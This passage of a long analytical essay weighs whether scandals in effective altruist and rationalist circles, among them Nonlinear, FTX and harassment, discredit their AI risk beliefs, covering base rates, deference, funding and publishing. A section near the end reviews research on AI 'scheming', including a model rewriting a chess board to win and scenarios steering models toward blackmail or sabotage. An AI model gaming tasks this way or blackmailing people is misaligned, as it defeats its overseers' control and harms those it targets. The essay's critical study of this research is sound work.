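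Within days Nonlinear said it disputed 85 of his claims. It published its full reply, with an appendix of about 200 pages, in December. The table lists some of the main disagreements.

| Subject | Pace's post | Nonlinear's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | Chloe agreed verbally to the equivalent of about $75,000 a year, but received $1,000 a month in cash plus basic costs such as rent, food and travel | A written contract offered $1,000 a month plus expenses, a package worth about $70,000 |
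| Living arrangements | The two women could not live apart from the founders | Alice lived and worked elsewhere for two of her four months |
| Drugs | A founder asked Alice to carry illegal drugs across a border | The founder asked for legal medicine from a pharmacy |
| Speaking out | The founders threatened retaliation | A founder asked Alice to stop spreading falsehoods and warned that the truth would end her career |

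Nonlinear's contract and screenshots count heavily against some of these claims, especially the one about Chloe's pay. But in its reply, Nonlinear largely concedes the facts behind the complaint Pace cared about most, that the founders silenced people who disagreed with them. Nonlinear says it is fair to warn someone before correcting their damaging lies about you. This would be a reasonable defence if Alice's claims were lies, but the warning would still frighten an employee who was telling the truth. Nonlinear also makes personal claims about the two women that aren't needed to judge whether a contract existed.

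*Effective Aspersions* (2023), by a law student who had not previously heard of Pace or Nonlinear, criticizes Pace's methods. It points out that his team spent around a thousand hours on the inquiry but told the founders about it less than a week before publication. The founders had one three-hour call with him, about 60 hours before the post went up. They asked for a week to gather evidence, and he refused. The podcaster Spencer Greenberg read a draft the day before publication and warned of falsehoods, some of which Pace corrected. Two hours before publication, Greenberg sent message records that contradicted another claim, but the team decided it was too late to change it.

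Nonlinear had threatened to sue if Pace published without waiting. His colleague Oliver Habryka saw the threat as intimidation and a reason to publish at once. But the threat doesn't explain why Pace waited until the last week to hear the founders' side. Only five people witnessed most of the disputed events, and he had relied on two of them for months. After a six-month inquiry, waiting another week would have done little harm and might have removed several errors. The critic also relies on Nonlinear's word in places, though, such as for the time Alice spent living elsewhere, for which the essay cites no document.

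The Nonlinear case does not fit well with the theory that the network discounts complaints, because readers of Pace's post mostly believed the accusers. They did so even though Pace had admitted that his search was one-sided and Greenberg objected in the comments. According to *Effective Aspersions*, readers heard Greenberg out politely but changed their minds very little.

Pace's reputation was part of the reason. He had expected people to take the accusations seriously if he vouched for them, and they did. The complaints had circulated for more than a year by then, and an anonymous post had repeated some of them in November 2022. Pace added both evidence and the word of someone the community trusted. Their response looks like deference, and it is closer to how a belief about AI might spread than anything in the Dill case.

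### The Centre's community health team

Anyone in EA with a complaint can take it to the Centre's community health team, where Wise works. She told TIME that she had received roughly 20 complaints a year for seven years, ranging from uncomfortable comments to serious allegations. The Centre has no list of who belongs to the movement and had no formal process for dealing with complaints, so she found it hard to say how common misconduct was. She prefers to impose restrictions as privately as possible, to protect the community without ruining someone who may be innocent.

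Pace's *Closing Notes* called the team an "institutionalized whisper network" that collected sensitive information and mostly couldn't use it. Four of his interviewees would speak only if he promised not to tell the team what they said, and some thought sharing information would hurt their chances of funding. He suspected the community would be better off without the team, because its existence gave people a false sense of safety.

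Chana, a manager on the team, replied under his post that "we don't see pursuing justice as our mission". She said the team tries to solve problems that could limit the movement's impact. She added that its members often lack permission to ask the accused for their side, and that some steps take too much time or carry too much legal risk. She rejected Pace's claim that they rarely use what they hear, but agreed that they should explain more clearly what people can expect. Another commenter pointed out that the public is more likely to hear about cases the team handled badly, because well-handled cases usually stay private.

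Telling people plainly that the team doesn't pursue justice is better than letting them assume that it does. But Chana's description puts the movement's impact first, and that may not always match a complainant's interests. The two often align, because abuse drives people away and damages the movement's reputation, but they conflict when the accused is unusually valuable to the movement or when a thorough inquiry would cause a public row. The team also belongs to one of the movement's central organisations, so its members are likely to know many of the people they have to judge.

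In 2023 the Centre also began planning research on how women and others experience the community. Members argued over whether an EA organisation could run such a study credibly. Some wanted an independent firm, while others feared that outsiders would ask the wrong questions.

### From complaints to doubts about AI

Critics go on to argue that people who discount complaints for the mission's sake will also discount doubts about the mission. Some evidence supports this. Commenters told Gopalakrishnan that her post did harm, and people told one of Bloomberg's sources that allegations held back AI safety. Jessica Taylor says people around MIRI gave her a similar reason for not discussing when powerful AI would arrive. Larissa Hesketh-Rowe, a former head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, told Bloomberg that people deferred to high-status members about the importance of AI risk.

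Someone who ignores a complaint because of the mission may still believe it, as the people around Pang apparently did. That is a moral failure, but it needn't involve a mistaken belief. Ignoring a doubt about AI risk for the same reason is circular, because the mission matters only if the doubt is wrong. A person who sincerely wants to do good should be eager to learn that the danger is small, because the money and years of work could then be put to better use.

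None of the misconduct cases shows people reasoning in circles about AI, though people do reason that way, especially when their jobs and friendships depend on the answer. The critics' step would need examples of people who argued that AI risk was low and then lost jobs, grants or friends as Bloomberg's source says she did. Taylor's account comes closest, but former colleagues dispute much of it. The FTX Future Fund instead offered prizes for arguments that would change its AI forecasts.

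It would also help to know how the same people handle complaints about someone whose work they consider unimportant. If they handle those just as badly, then friendship and poor procedures are to blame, and the mission adds little to the explanation. Friends and amateurs have mishandled complaints in many communities that have no concern with AI.

Insiders also exposed several of these cases, so the network was not completely closed. Former partners publicly accused Dill, and CFAR later published a detailed list of its own mistakes. Pace, who normally worked on LessWrong, investigated Nonlinear and posted the result where the founders' friends and funders would read it. Many of TIME's sources had belonged to the movement or lived among its members.

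But the official channels had usually failed before anyone went public. CFAR banned Dill eight months after the first complaint, and only because the accusations had appeared on Medium. Pace doesn't want to investigate anyone else unless someone pays for it, and he warned readers not to assume that there is "a lifeguard on duty". Cases that nobody had the time or courage to write up remain unknown, so we can't infer from the exposed ones how often the network corrects itself.

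Publishing a doubt about AI risk is probably easier than publishing a complaint, because the writer doesn't need a victim's consent, private messages or a plan for dealing with a defamation suit. The treatment of complaints may therefore make the network look more hostile to doubters than it is. But a doubt is harder to prove. Nonlinear could produce a contract to show that Pace was wrong about Chloe's pay, while no such document can settle what a future AI will do.

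## Whether such episodes are more common here than elsewhere

The episodes are evidence about this network in particular only if they happen more often in it than in comparable groups. Checking this requires the number of episodes, the number of people in the network, the period covered, and the same figures for a fair comparison group. For most of the episodes, at least one of these is missing.

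Comparing rates is least informative for FTX. Effective altruism had two very large donors, and one of them committed fraud. A fraud rate of 50% would be alarming among 200 such donors, but with only two it means almost nothing.

### Six groups among how many people?

Brennan counts "perhaps half a dozen" small groups with very strange beliefs in the rationalist community. Assuming six groups in 15 years, the rate is 0.2 groups per 1,000 person-years if the community has 2,000 members (30,000 person-years), and 0.02 if it has 20,000.

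Whether six such groups in 15 years is a high number for the rationalist community depends on the community's size. Suppose other subcultures produce such groups at a rate of 0.05 per 1,000 members per year, an invented figure. We would then expect 1.5 groups in 15 years from a community of 2,000, and six would be four times that number. We would expect 15 from a community of 20,000, and six would be less than half that number.

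The most careful estimate of community size is for effective altruism. Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2019* compared its respondents with several groups of roughly known size. For example, 907 respondents belonged to a local group, while organisers put regular attendance at 2,124. Comparisons like this suggested that about 40% of highly engaged people had taken the survey. It had 926 such respondents, which implies about 2,315 in all.

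Less engaged people are harder to count, because nobody knows what share of them answered. If 30% did, the movement had about 4,800 people, and if only 10% did, it had about 9,600. Rethink Priorities estimated 6,500 active members, with a 90% range from 4,700 to 10,000. The total also depends on who counts as a member. One earlier estimate put the people who regularly attend events, post online or work for EA organisations at 500 to 2,000, while the EA Forum thread *What is the size of the EA community?* mentions 17,571 members of the movement's Facebook group in November 2019. These figures are only a guide, because Brennan's groups grew up among rationalists, who overlap with effective altruists but are not the same people.

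The same definition of the community has to be used to count both the episodes and the members. One of the men accused of murder in the Zizian cases apparently had little connection to the community beyond reading LaSota's blog. If that makes him a member, then everyone else who reads rationalist blogs is a member too, and the community is far larger. A critic who uses a broad definition to count scandals and a narrow one to count members will get an alarming rate for almost any movement.

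The count of six groups is also loose. Brennan says some of them did no harm beyond "bad takes" and leaves those unnamed to protect people's privacy. Counting only Leverage, Black Lotus and the Zizians halves the rate. A count this small also depends heavily on chance. If the long-run average were six groups in 15 years, a given 15-year period would still have three or fewer about 15% of the time, and ten or more about 8% of the time.

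Killings are easier to count than strange groups because police everywhere record them. But members of a single group of about nine people are accused of all the killings, so when comparing rates, the killings are closer to one event than to four.

### Compared with whom?

Every obvious comparison group resembles the AI safety community in only some respects. University students are young and educated, but universities employ people whose job is to handle complaints. Technology firms hire from much the same pool as AI safety organisations, but their staff mostly don't live together or share a mission to save the world. Churches combine a mission with a social life, but their members are of all ages and seldom depend on the congregation for a salary.

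Other Bay Area subcultures are probably the fairest comparison for high-demand groups. Brennan mentions Esalen, a retreat centre known for group therapy, and Circling, a practice in which people talk at length about how they are relating to each other in the moment. Both became absorbed in the workings of the mind, as Leverage did. The comparison shows that this interest is common in the region, but it does not show whether the harm is also common, because Brennan does not count the groups around Esalen and Circling that went wrong.

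A fair comparison also has to account for who joins. According to Brennan, most members of the dysfunctional groups were in a precarious position. Many were mentally ill, traumatised, out of work or barely able to pay for somewhere to sleep, and transgender people who had lost their families were especially likely to be among them. A subculture that welcomes such people may have more bad groups than one that turns them away, even if it treats everyone better.

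Brennan thinks the rationalist community's founding essays attract people who want a trustworthy authority to remake their minds and give them a part in saving humanity. If so, a high rate of scandals would be partly the community's own doing, but it still wouldn't be evidence about whether AI is dangerous.

Comparing the psychotic episodes around MIRI with the rate in the general population would also be misleading. Jessica Taylor, for example, was taking psychedelics before hers. A better comparison would be the rate among young adults who take similar drugs and sleep as little. Effective altruists have surveyed their own mental health, but the 2021 survey, with 352 responses, was designed to learn what members with problems go through, not how common the problems are.

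### Figures on harassment

Sexual harassment is the only kind of misconduct for which anyone has compared numbers for EA with numbers for other institutions. In *EA sexual harassment*, a post on the EA Forum, Nathan Young (2026) argued that the evidence does not show the movement to be unusually bad. He started with the 19 cases of interpersonal harm that Wise (2022) listed for the previous year in *The community health team’s work on interpersonal harm in the community*. He judged that between three and six of these clearly involved sexual misconduct, divided by 4,700 to 10,000 members, and compared the result with figures from universities and workplaces.

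| Group | What the figure counts | Rate per year |
|---|---|---|
| EA, all 19 cases | Anything from uncomfortable interactions to serious allegations that reached the Centre's team | 0.19–0.40% |
| EA, sexual misconduct only | Three to six of those cases | 0.03–0.13% |
| Harvard, Stanford and MIT, disclosures | Reports to the office that handles sex discrimination under the US law known as Title IX | 0.6–2% |
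| The same universities, investigations | Formal investigations by that office | 0.09–0.17% |
| Women in US workplaces | The 35% who told a 2024 survey that they had been harassed during their careers, converted to a yearly rate | 1–5% |

The rows measure different things, as several commenters objected, so EA may not do as well as it appears to. Surveys pick up experiences that nobody reported, so they give much higher figures than complaints offices do. When the Association of American Universities surveyed 33 research universities in 2019, 41.8% of students said they had experienced sexual harassment, a far higher share than report it to any university office.

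EA's figure probably also undercounts the reports themselves. On an American campus, many employees must pass on what a student tells them, so reports reach one office. In EA, a woman might complain to her employer, a local organiser or the manager of a shared workspace, and the Centre would never hear of it. One critic first thought the true number of reports might be hundreds of times higher, then lowered his estimate to roughly 2 to 20 times, as Young understood him. Young could see a case for five times.

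These corrections are large enough to change the result. Multiplying by two leaves EA far below the universities, but multiplying by 20 gives 0.6–2.6%, about the same as the universities' disclosure rate. Who counts as a member matters here too, since many of the people in Young's total only read articles and give to charity, and so rarely meet other effective altruists in person. Dividing by the 2,315 highly engaged members instead, and accepting Young's factor of five, gives a rate of 0.6–1.3%, again within the universities' range. Young's figures are some evidence that EA is not many times worse than a top university, but they can't show that it is better.

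Asking everyone the same questions would avoid most of these problems. The closest to this is a 2018 survey of readers of Scott Alexander's blog. Of the women who identified as effective altruists, 18% said they had been sexually harassed at work at some point in their lives, compared with 20% of the other women. Outside work, the figures were 57% and 61%. Only 99 of the women were effective altruists, so gaps this small could easily be due to chance. Most of the harassment also presumably happened outside the effective altruism community, because even keen effective altruists spend much of their lives among other people.

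Among women in California, where members are more likely to work and socialise together, effective altruists consistently reported more harassment than others did. That would fit the stories from the Bay Area. But the effective altruists were also younger, and far more of them were polyamorous. The gap remained after adjusting for polyamory and sexuality, but nobody adjusted for age. The samples were also even smaller.

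In 2023 the Centre began planning research that was meant to supply better data. In *Plans for investigating and improving the experience of women*, Catherine announced that the community health team would combine survey answers, event feedback and the reports it received. She was open to finding that things were "really bad" or that they were not. According to Young, the project went on to include about 40 interviews, but he could not find any published findings when he looked in 2026.

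The team also commissioned a survey on sexual harassment, which was due to close in January 2024. Its results would be the best evidence for answering the movement's critics, but they don't seem to be public either. A companion survey on general satisfaction came out within months. *Updates on Community Health Survey Results* (Moss, 2024) reported average satisfaction of 6.77 out of 10 in that survey, down from 6.99 just after FTX collapsed. The harassment results may be unpublished because they were bad, or because the sample was small enough for readers to recognise individuals.

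### Why the known cases mislead

Even a perfect count of the known episodes would be a poor guide to how common misconduct is, because some kinds become public far more easily than others.

News coverage makes the rationalists look worse. One person Brennan interviewed suspected that rationalists are no more dysfunctional than anyone else, "just more interestingly dysfunctional". A stabbing over unpaid rent is usually a local crime story, but newspapers in other countries report it when the accused have a theory of blackmail and believe that each person contains two selves. Readers then remember the strange case and never hear of the ordinary ones they would need for a comparison.

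The movements also write about their own scandals, as CFAR and Ben Pace did, which makes such episodes more visible. Many companies would have settled these matters privately. When Young's old university, Durham, made it easier to report sexual assault, it came at or near the top of British universities for reported assaults, though students there were not necessarily in more danger than before.

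Fear, by contrast, lowers the count. Some of TIME's sources feared retaliation, and other women presumably said nothing to anyone. A commenter on Young's post said that men had flirted with her or pursued her at more than half of the ten or so EA conferences she had attended, but at none of about 20 other professional conferences. She reported none of it, partly to stay on good terms with the men but mainly because she couldn't tell what the rules were in a community that was both her profession and her social life.

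Her comparison is useful because one person judged both settings by the same standard. Other women commenting on the same post drew the opposite conclusion. One who works in Washington wrote that drunk older men routinely grope women at work events there, and that when something similar happened at an AI policy event with ties to EA, the organisers were far more helpful than she had expected. These comments can't show how common such episodes are in either setting. The women who wrote them were all still interested enough in EA to read its forum, so those who left in disgust are mostly missing from the thread, as they are from surveys of the movement.

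Some victims stay silent in every community, so underreporting biases a comparison only if it is more common in one than in another. It may be more common here because there are only a handful of funders and because friends and colleagues overlap. It may also be less common here, since the Centre pays several people to receive complaints and accepts them anonymously. Without surveys, nobody can say which effect is stronger.

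### The objection to asking

Many people find the question distasteful. In a comment on Young's post, a woman who organises events for the movement wrote that she found it strange that people who want to reduce suffering retreat into "well, what's the baseline?" when discussing sexual harassment. She argued that effective altruists already give more than average and still encourage one another to give. If 8% of people at her events were harassed and the usual figure was 10%, she would mention this in the first paragraph of a report and spend the rest on what to do about it.

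Others objected that their concern had never been the number of cases. Early in 2026 a woman published an account of sexual harassment by a colleague at the Centre for Effective Altruism and of the Centre's poor response. The Centre has since apologised and admitted substantial mistakes. One commenter complained that the Centre had failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the harassment, and a comparison with other employers wouldn't change that.

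They are right about complaints. Whether the Centre handled hers properly depends on what its managers knew and did, and any mishandling would be just as wrong if every other charity in London behaved worse. The Centre's general policy can also be judged without such comparisons. Catherine says that after a serious offence such as assault, the value of a person's work makes no difference to whether the Centre wants them at its events. But when the behaviour is minor or the reports are only rumours, the team may let a grant or an invitation go ahead if the people deciding see a lot of value in it. One can object to that discretion without knowing how often the team uses it.

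People who cite the scandals as evidence that the network's AI risk beliefs are unreliable, unlike the complainants, blame something peculiar to this network, so they need to show that such episodes are more common here than elsewhere. It is still reasonable to be suspicious of people whose first response is that others are no better, since that is a familiar excuse. Young also points out that the comparison has a practical use. If harassment here were much more common than at universities, copying what universities do would probably help, and if it were already rarer, the movement would have to look elsewhere for ideas.

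One longtime member of EA applied the same test to the network's thinking. She wrote that she could list many cases of groupthink in the movement but could not name another community of similar size that did better, and that most did worse. Groupthink is hard to see from inside a community, so her impression needs checking against how people in the network form their beliefs about AI.

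## How AI risk beliefs spread through a close network

A person can first meet the argument for AI risk on a web forum, discuss it in a student group, train on a programme for newcomers and then take a job at a safety organisation, always among people who were already worried. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* opens with an imaginary student who takes much the same path. If that path favours worried people and keeps them worried, the network's agreement about AI risk is weaker evidence than it seems, even if nobody in the network behaves badly.

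Shazeda Ahmed and her colleagues, who started their study at Princeton in 2022, concluded that recruiting people and producing knowledge reinforce each other. In a podcast interview, Overthink's *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed said that recruits tended to come from a few subjects, such as computer science, mathematics and physics, and to read the same handful of books. Supporters had also set up their own charities, think tanks and polling organisations.

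The researchers started with the FTX Future Fund, which probably made the field's ties to EA look stronger than they would in a sample of everyone who studies AI safety. They also describe one community without comparing it with another. Chemists also train one another and read one another's papers, so the critics need to show that people in this network would fail to notice if they were wrong. Some of the channels through which beliefs spread in the network are more worrying than others.

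### Deference and friendship

As a former head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, Larissa Hesketh-Rowe was well placed to see people deferring to high-status members about AI risk. But this is one person's impression, and it doesn't show how many people deferred or how much.

Deferring to other people's judgment is often sensible. Most people who believe that the climate is warming have never checked a temperature record. But when the person whose judgment others rely on is mistaken, everyone who defers to that person, directly or through others, adopts the mistake.

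Suppose a respected leader puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20%, while newcomers judging only by the arguments would average 4%. If each newcomer settles halfway between their own estimate and the leader's, they will average 12%. Had the leader said 1%, they would have averaged 2.5%. Deference therefore pulls newcomers towards the leader's estimate, which may be too high or too low. It also halves the differences between newcomers' estimates, so they seem to agree more than they would have from the arguments alone.

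People in the field know about the problem of deference. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) asked interviewees for their views on AI risk and on the community's biggest mistakes, and told them to answer as far as possible from their own understanding, without deferring to others.

Friendship spreads these beliefs more slowly. Ahmed remembers people from the Bay Area who wore EA merchandise while telling her they weren't really effective altruists and just liked the community. She thinks many people join because they want somewhere to talk about these worries without being treated as cranks. Outsiders often did treat them that way. Naomi Saphra, a Harvard researcher, told Transformer that academics used to be as suspicious of the field as they would be of somebody "trying to recruit you to their religion".

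A person who found friends and perhaps a partner through a shared worry about AI has a lot to lose by dropping it, even if nobody threatens them. Friendship probably preserves beliefs more than it creates them, and since most people in these circles are worried about AI, their friendships make them slower to stop worrying when the evidence changes.

### Training and hiring

The best-known training programme is MATS, which pairs people early in their careers with experienced safety researchers. Transformer reports that applications to MATS rose about twentyfold in three years and that the programme's admission rate is now nearly as low as Harvard's. A small circle of donors with ties to EA funds MATS and similar programmes, such as ARENA.

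Graduates then apply to organisations whose staff often know one another. METR, a nonprofit that tests how capable AI systems are, has hired people from the funders Coefficient Giving and Longview Philanthropy, and from 80,000 Hours. Alex Altair, who was choosing researchers for his team, told Transformer that it was much easier to take on someone he already knew than to vet a stranger from the internet. This saves time, but it also puts strangers with unusual opinions at a disadvantage to friends with familiar ones.

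Even if hiring were completely fair, people working on AI safety would be more worried on average than everyone who has considered the arguments. Suppose 100 students study the case for AI risk. Fifty decide that the chance of catastrophe is 1%, thirty say 5% and twenty say 20%, so the average is 6%. If only those who said at least 5% go into safety work, the recruits' average is 11%. That is nearly twice the average for all the students, although no recruit has changed their mind or been misled.

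This effect pushes estimates upwards, and it is probably the strongest reason not to treat the opinion of safety researchers as that of everyone competent to judge. It occurs in other fields too, since people who study earthquakes or vaccines also tend to think their subject matters. It may weaken as AI safety becomes fashionable. Ahmed mentions salaries of perhaps $400,000 for alignment work at Anthropic, which attract people who aren't especially frightened, though once hired they have a financial reason to think the problem deserves attention.

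### Money from a few donors

Coefficient Giving's $205 million gives one organisation a good deal of influence over which questions people work on. It is also Transformer's main funder, so the article's criticism of this arrangement is a small sign that its funding does not prevent all criticism.

Transformer's example is mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model's internal calculations produce its answers. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest "misguided" and traced it to Anthropic's leaders and the grantmakers associated with them. But *A Genealogy of AI Safety* reports that interpretability receives about 37 times the scientific attention that its roughly $1 million in grants would predict. Both accounts could be partly right, because a count of grants leaves out what Anthropic and other companies spend on their own researchers.

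Critics such as Timnit Gebru suspect that the donors' money makes people more alarmed about AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is far more alarmed than the donors, makes the opposite complaint, that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) based its grants on beliefs that were much too calm. His main examples are two reports by its staff. In 2020, Ajeya Cotra put the median date for human-level AI about 30 years away. Joe Carlsmith later estimated the risk of catastrophe at around 5% by multiplying the probabilities of several steps, a method Yudkowsky thinks badly understates the danger. He recalls staff telling him in person that views like these would determine whether MIRI got funding.

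Yudkowsky is relying on his memory of those conversations, and his institute wanted the money. Some effective altruists who replied to him thought he had the history wrong. One of them believed people around Open Philanthropy generally expected powerful AI sooner than Cotra forecast in her report. But Ahmed, who dislikes much of what Yudkowsky stands for, supports him on one point. She said that people who want to halt AI development until proper safeguards exist are "not particularly well funded".

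Donors who think AI risk is serious but manageable have little reason to fund someone who thinks it is negligible, and perhaps not much more reason to fund someone who thinks the research is hopeless. Their money would then pull the field towards their own estimate, leaving it more worried than an AI researcher who thinks the subject is silly but less worried than Yudkowsky. The recent growth of government funding should weaken this effect, unless officials take their advice mainly from the same people.

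### Publishing on the network's own forums

Many safety researchers post their work on LessWrong or as preprints, which are papers released before peer review. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for deception, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he considers far too long for such a fast-moving field. People who expect human-level AI within a couple of years have even less patience for journals.

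In 2023, the AI professor David Krueger reported three other reasons he had heard from safety researchers outside universities: they didn't know how to write machine learning papers, they were too busy, and everyone they wanted to talk to was already working with them. The last is the most worrying, because outsiders are the people most likely to find a mistake that insiders all share.

According to *From Paperclips to Bombs*, LessWrong moderators check every newcomer's first contribution by hand, and readers vote posts up or down, with some users' votes counting for more than others'. The AI Alignment Forum, a more selective offshoot, admits people who have earned the trust of existing members, usually by posting good work on LessWrong, and doing alignment research for a living is not enough to get in. These rules keep out a lot of nonsense, but a sceptical professor has to win over the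 community before she can take full part in the discussion.

Peer review is less rigorous than it sounds. Machine learning researchers of all viewpoints now release preprints, and reviewers for the big conferences are so overworked that some have ChatGPT do their reviews. Transformer's reporter is critical of LessWrong but also credits it with detailed, good-natured discussions that are rare in journals. Outsiders can read the arguments there and reply elsewhere, which they could not do with the secret research at MIRI that Jessica Taylor described.

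AI companies filter their employees' work differently. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, legal and communications staff checked papers for anything unflattering. Another former researcher said it was much easier to make claims there about how good AI would be than about its drawbacks. Companies that employ many safety researchers may therefore hold back some of the evidence for risk, while people on outside forums welcome it.

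### Schemers and chimpanzees

The clearest example of closeness affecting research comes from AI safety researchers themselves. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield, Luettgau and ten colleagues, all at the UK government's AI Security Institute, reviewed experiments on "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues goals its developers don't want. They compared these experiments with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes.

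Early research on teaching apes sign language caused great excitement. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and, on seeing a swan, signed "water bird". The psychologist Herb Terrace later recorded the exchanges between his own chimpanzee, Nim, and its trainers, and counted the signs instead of collecting the most impressive ones. He found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it, and funding for the field collapsed after he published. The researchers had lived with their animals, badly wanted them to talk, and never worked out how often a sensible-looking combination would turn up by chance.

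Summerfield and colleagues found similar weaknesses in the research on scheming:

- **Missing comparisons.** In one experiment, researchers instructed a model to give wrong answers to questions about dangerous subjects, and it did. They warned governments about models that hide their abilities, but the result could equally mean that models follow instructions.
- **Loose definitions.** In a study of models cheating at chess, the researchers' definition of a hack included unexpected moves, which might simply have been bad ones. Summerfield's team accepted the finding for one model, OpenAI's o3, which tried to rewrite the board in 74% of its games.
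- **Loaded stories.** Some researchers built elaborate scenarios that steered a model towards blackmail or sabotage, then reported what it did as a sign of its tendencies.

As far as the team could tell, none of the main studies they reviewed had passed formal peer review. They noted that "a small set of overlapping authors" from a "tight-knit community" had written most of the studies, and warned of groupthink. They argued that people who sincerely fear AI may be too ready to see rogue behaviour in an ambiguous result.

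This is better evidence for the critics than any scandal, because it identifies faults in the research itself, and the faults mostly exaggerate the danger. But the team chose which studies to discuss and did not count how often researchers outside the community make the same mistakes. They note that selective reporting also affects work on AI's social harms. Their review covers experiments only up to mid-2025, so it can't be used to judge the strength of later evidence. They say they want better experiments because they take the risks seriously, and they do not claim that scheming is unlikely in future systems.

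Some remedies are straightforward. Summerfield's team asks researchers to use control groups and count how often a behaviour occurs. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes a code of practice that would require researchers to share their materials publicly, so that outsiders could check a claim without trusting the person who made it.

### Who works with whom

Two studies have measured how separate AI safety researchers are from AI ethics researchers, who include many of their best-known critics. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, collected 6,442 papers from 12 conferences held between 2020 and 2025. They used keywords to label each paper and author as safety, ethics or mixed, then linked any two people who had written a paper together, leaving out authors with only one paper.

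Of the links counted, 83.1% joined people from the same field. The share was 73.5% among links involving safety researchers and 68.2% among links involving ethics researchers. The overall figure is higher than both because each link between the fields counts once in the total but lowers both fields' shares. The percentages imply that for every 100 links between two safety researchers, there were about 77 between two ethics researchers and 36 between the fields. If researchers had chosen their partners at random, about half of the links would have stayed within one field.

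The headline exaggerates a real divide. Those three percentages fit together exactly if the count leaves out links to authors with a mixed record, who made up 51% of the network. Roytburg and Miller also emphasise the reliance on a few go-betweens, since the best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58% of the shortest paths between the fields. But the figure was still about 53% when they shuffled the labels at random, so most of that concentration is unrelated to the split between safety and ethics.

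Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, used a language model to score how seriously 3,555 AI safety and AI ethics papers, including preprints from safety organisations, engaged with the other field. The model classed 95.4% as disengaged. Ethics papers were more likely than safety papers to ignore the other field completely (75% against 60%). The researchers checked a sample of the scores by hand. They agreed with the model only moderately at first, and substantially after reading its reasons and changing some of their own scores.

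Much of this disengagement is harmless, since a paper on preventing a robot from crashing has no need to discuss bias in hiring software. Neither study measures beliefs about catastrophe, and many authors on the safety side work on ordinary technical faults and have no connection to EA. Still, the figures suggest that safety researchers seldom have to answer these critics in their own papers. The figures reflect just as poorly on the critics, who keep to themselves at least as much.

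### Disagreement and internal criticism

People in the network give very different estimates of AI risk, so deference and money don't completely control their opinions. Yudkowsky thinks disaster is close to certain on the present course, Carlsmith put the risk at about 5% in his report, and the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord put it at 10% in his book *The Precipice*. These estimates don't all cover exactly the same event or period, but differences in definition can't explain a gap that large.

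They have also disagreed about dates. In 2017, an effective altruist who later answered Yudkowsky's complaint asked colleagues at Nick Bostrom's Oxford institute to draw curves showing when they expected human-level AI. They didn't see one another's answers. The eight median dates were 2024, 2032, 2034 (three times), 2035, 2054 and 2079. Five of them fall within three years of one another, which might reflect shared evidence or shared conversations, but the other three are decades apart.

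Almost everyone in these examples, though, thinks the risk is large enough to deserve years of work, as one would expect if people who put it near zero rarely join. The wide range of estimates is good evidence against a party line on how likely catastrophe is, but weaker evidence that members have seriously considered whether the whole worry is mistaken.

Funders have paid people to challenge their views. In September 2022 Nick Beckstead announced the FTX Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize. The fund published its own estimates, including a 15% chance of an existential catastrophe from loss of control if human-level AI arrived by 2070. It offered between $15,000 and $1.5 million for arguments that changed those estimates, and a large enough change in either direction could win the top prize. FTX went bankrupt before the fund could award the prizes. Open Philanthropy ran a contest with $225,000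 in prizes in 2023, and several winners argued that the danger was smaller or more distant than many in the field believed.

These contests are hard to reconcile with the picture of a network that punishes all doubt. But they were less open than they sound, because the funders judged the entries, and a critic who rejected the funders' whole way of estimating probabilities would have had trouble winning. Yudkowsky grants that people at Open Philanthropy could voice different opinions, but asks whether any of the dissenters ever controlled much money. This is a harder objection, because an organisation can listen to its critics for years without changing what it does.

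The fullest internal critique, *Doing EA Better*, was written anonymously by effective altruists and appeared in January 2023. It argued that the movement was too homogeneous, depended too much on a few donors and senior figures, and welcomed small corrections more readily than criticism of its foundations. It also claimed that many members who agreed kept quiet to protect their careers and chances of funding. Readers can't check how many such members there are, but the writers' anonymity is some evidence of the fear they describe, though the movement's main forum did publish the critique.

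### What the scandals add

Most of these channels make people in the network more worried than they would be if they had studied AI risk on their own. Selection does this before anyone exerts pressure, because fear brings people into the field, and that fear can then affect how they interpret an experiment. Company publishing rules have the opposite effect, and donors restrain the most pessimistic. Overall, the network probably increases worry, but nobody has measured by how much, and surveys of people outside it can give only a rough idea.

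The scandals add little to our understanding of how AI risk beliefs spread, because they are indirect evidence and researchers can study the spread directly. Bankman-Fried's rise shows how readily some leaders trusted an insider, but researchers can see the effects of deference and concentrated funding without knowing anything about FTX. The Zizians' crimes are not evidence of how a grantmaker or a LessWrong reader estimates AI risk.

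Some people kept quiet about Bankman-Fried or about sexual misconduct because they feared for their careers. A junior researcher who doubts the risk from AI might well keep quiet for the same reason, since the same employers and donors decide who gets paid to work on AI safety. She can, however, look for work at a university or an AI company, where plenty of people would agree with her.

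## When a scandal is evidence against a belief

Few people have worked through the case for or against AI risk on their own. Most have read an article or two, noticed which clever people were worried and which were dismissive, and sided with one group. A scandal among the worried people should weaken these readers' belief in AI risk only as far as it gives them reason to doubt that group's judgement about AI.

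### Where a belief comes from

The genetic fallacy is the mistake of judging a claim solely by its origin. A University of Groningen textbook credits the term to the philosophers Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel, and gives the example of calling the Volkswagen Beetle a terrible car because Hitler designed it. Guilt by association is the closely related mistake of rejecting a claim because bad people also believe it.

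*Why the Genetic Fallacy Is Not a Fallacy* (2021), on the Blog of the American Philosophical Association, recounts that researchers in Nazi Germany discovered that smoking harms bystanders. Hitler, who hated smoking, gave his own money to an institute that studied its dangers. When Western countries later considered smoking bans, the tobacco industry reminded people of this history, but second-hand smoke is just as harmful no matter who discovered the harm.

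Someone who rejects AI risk beliefs because the Zizians share them makes the same mistake. The killings might be a reason to ignore the Zizians' opinions about AI, but many other people reached similar opinions independently of LaSota.

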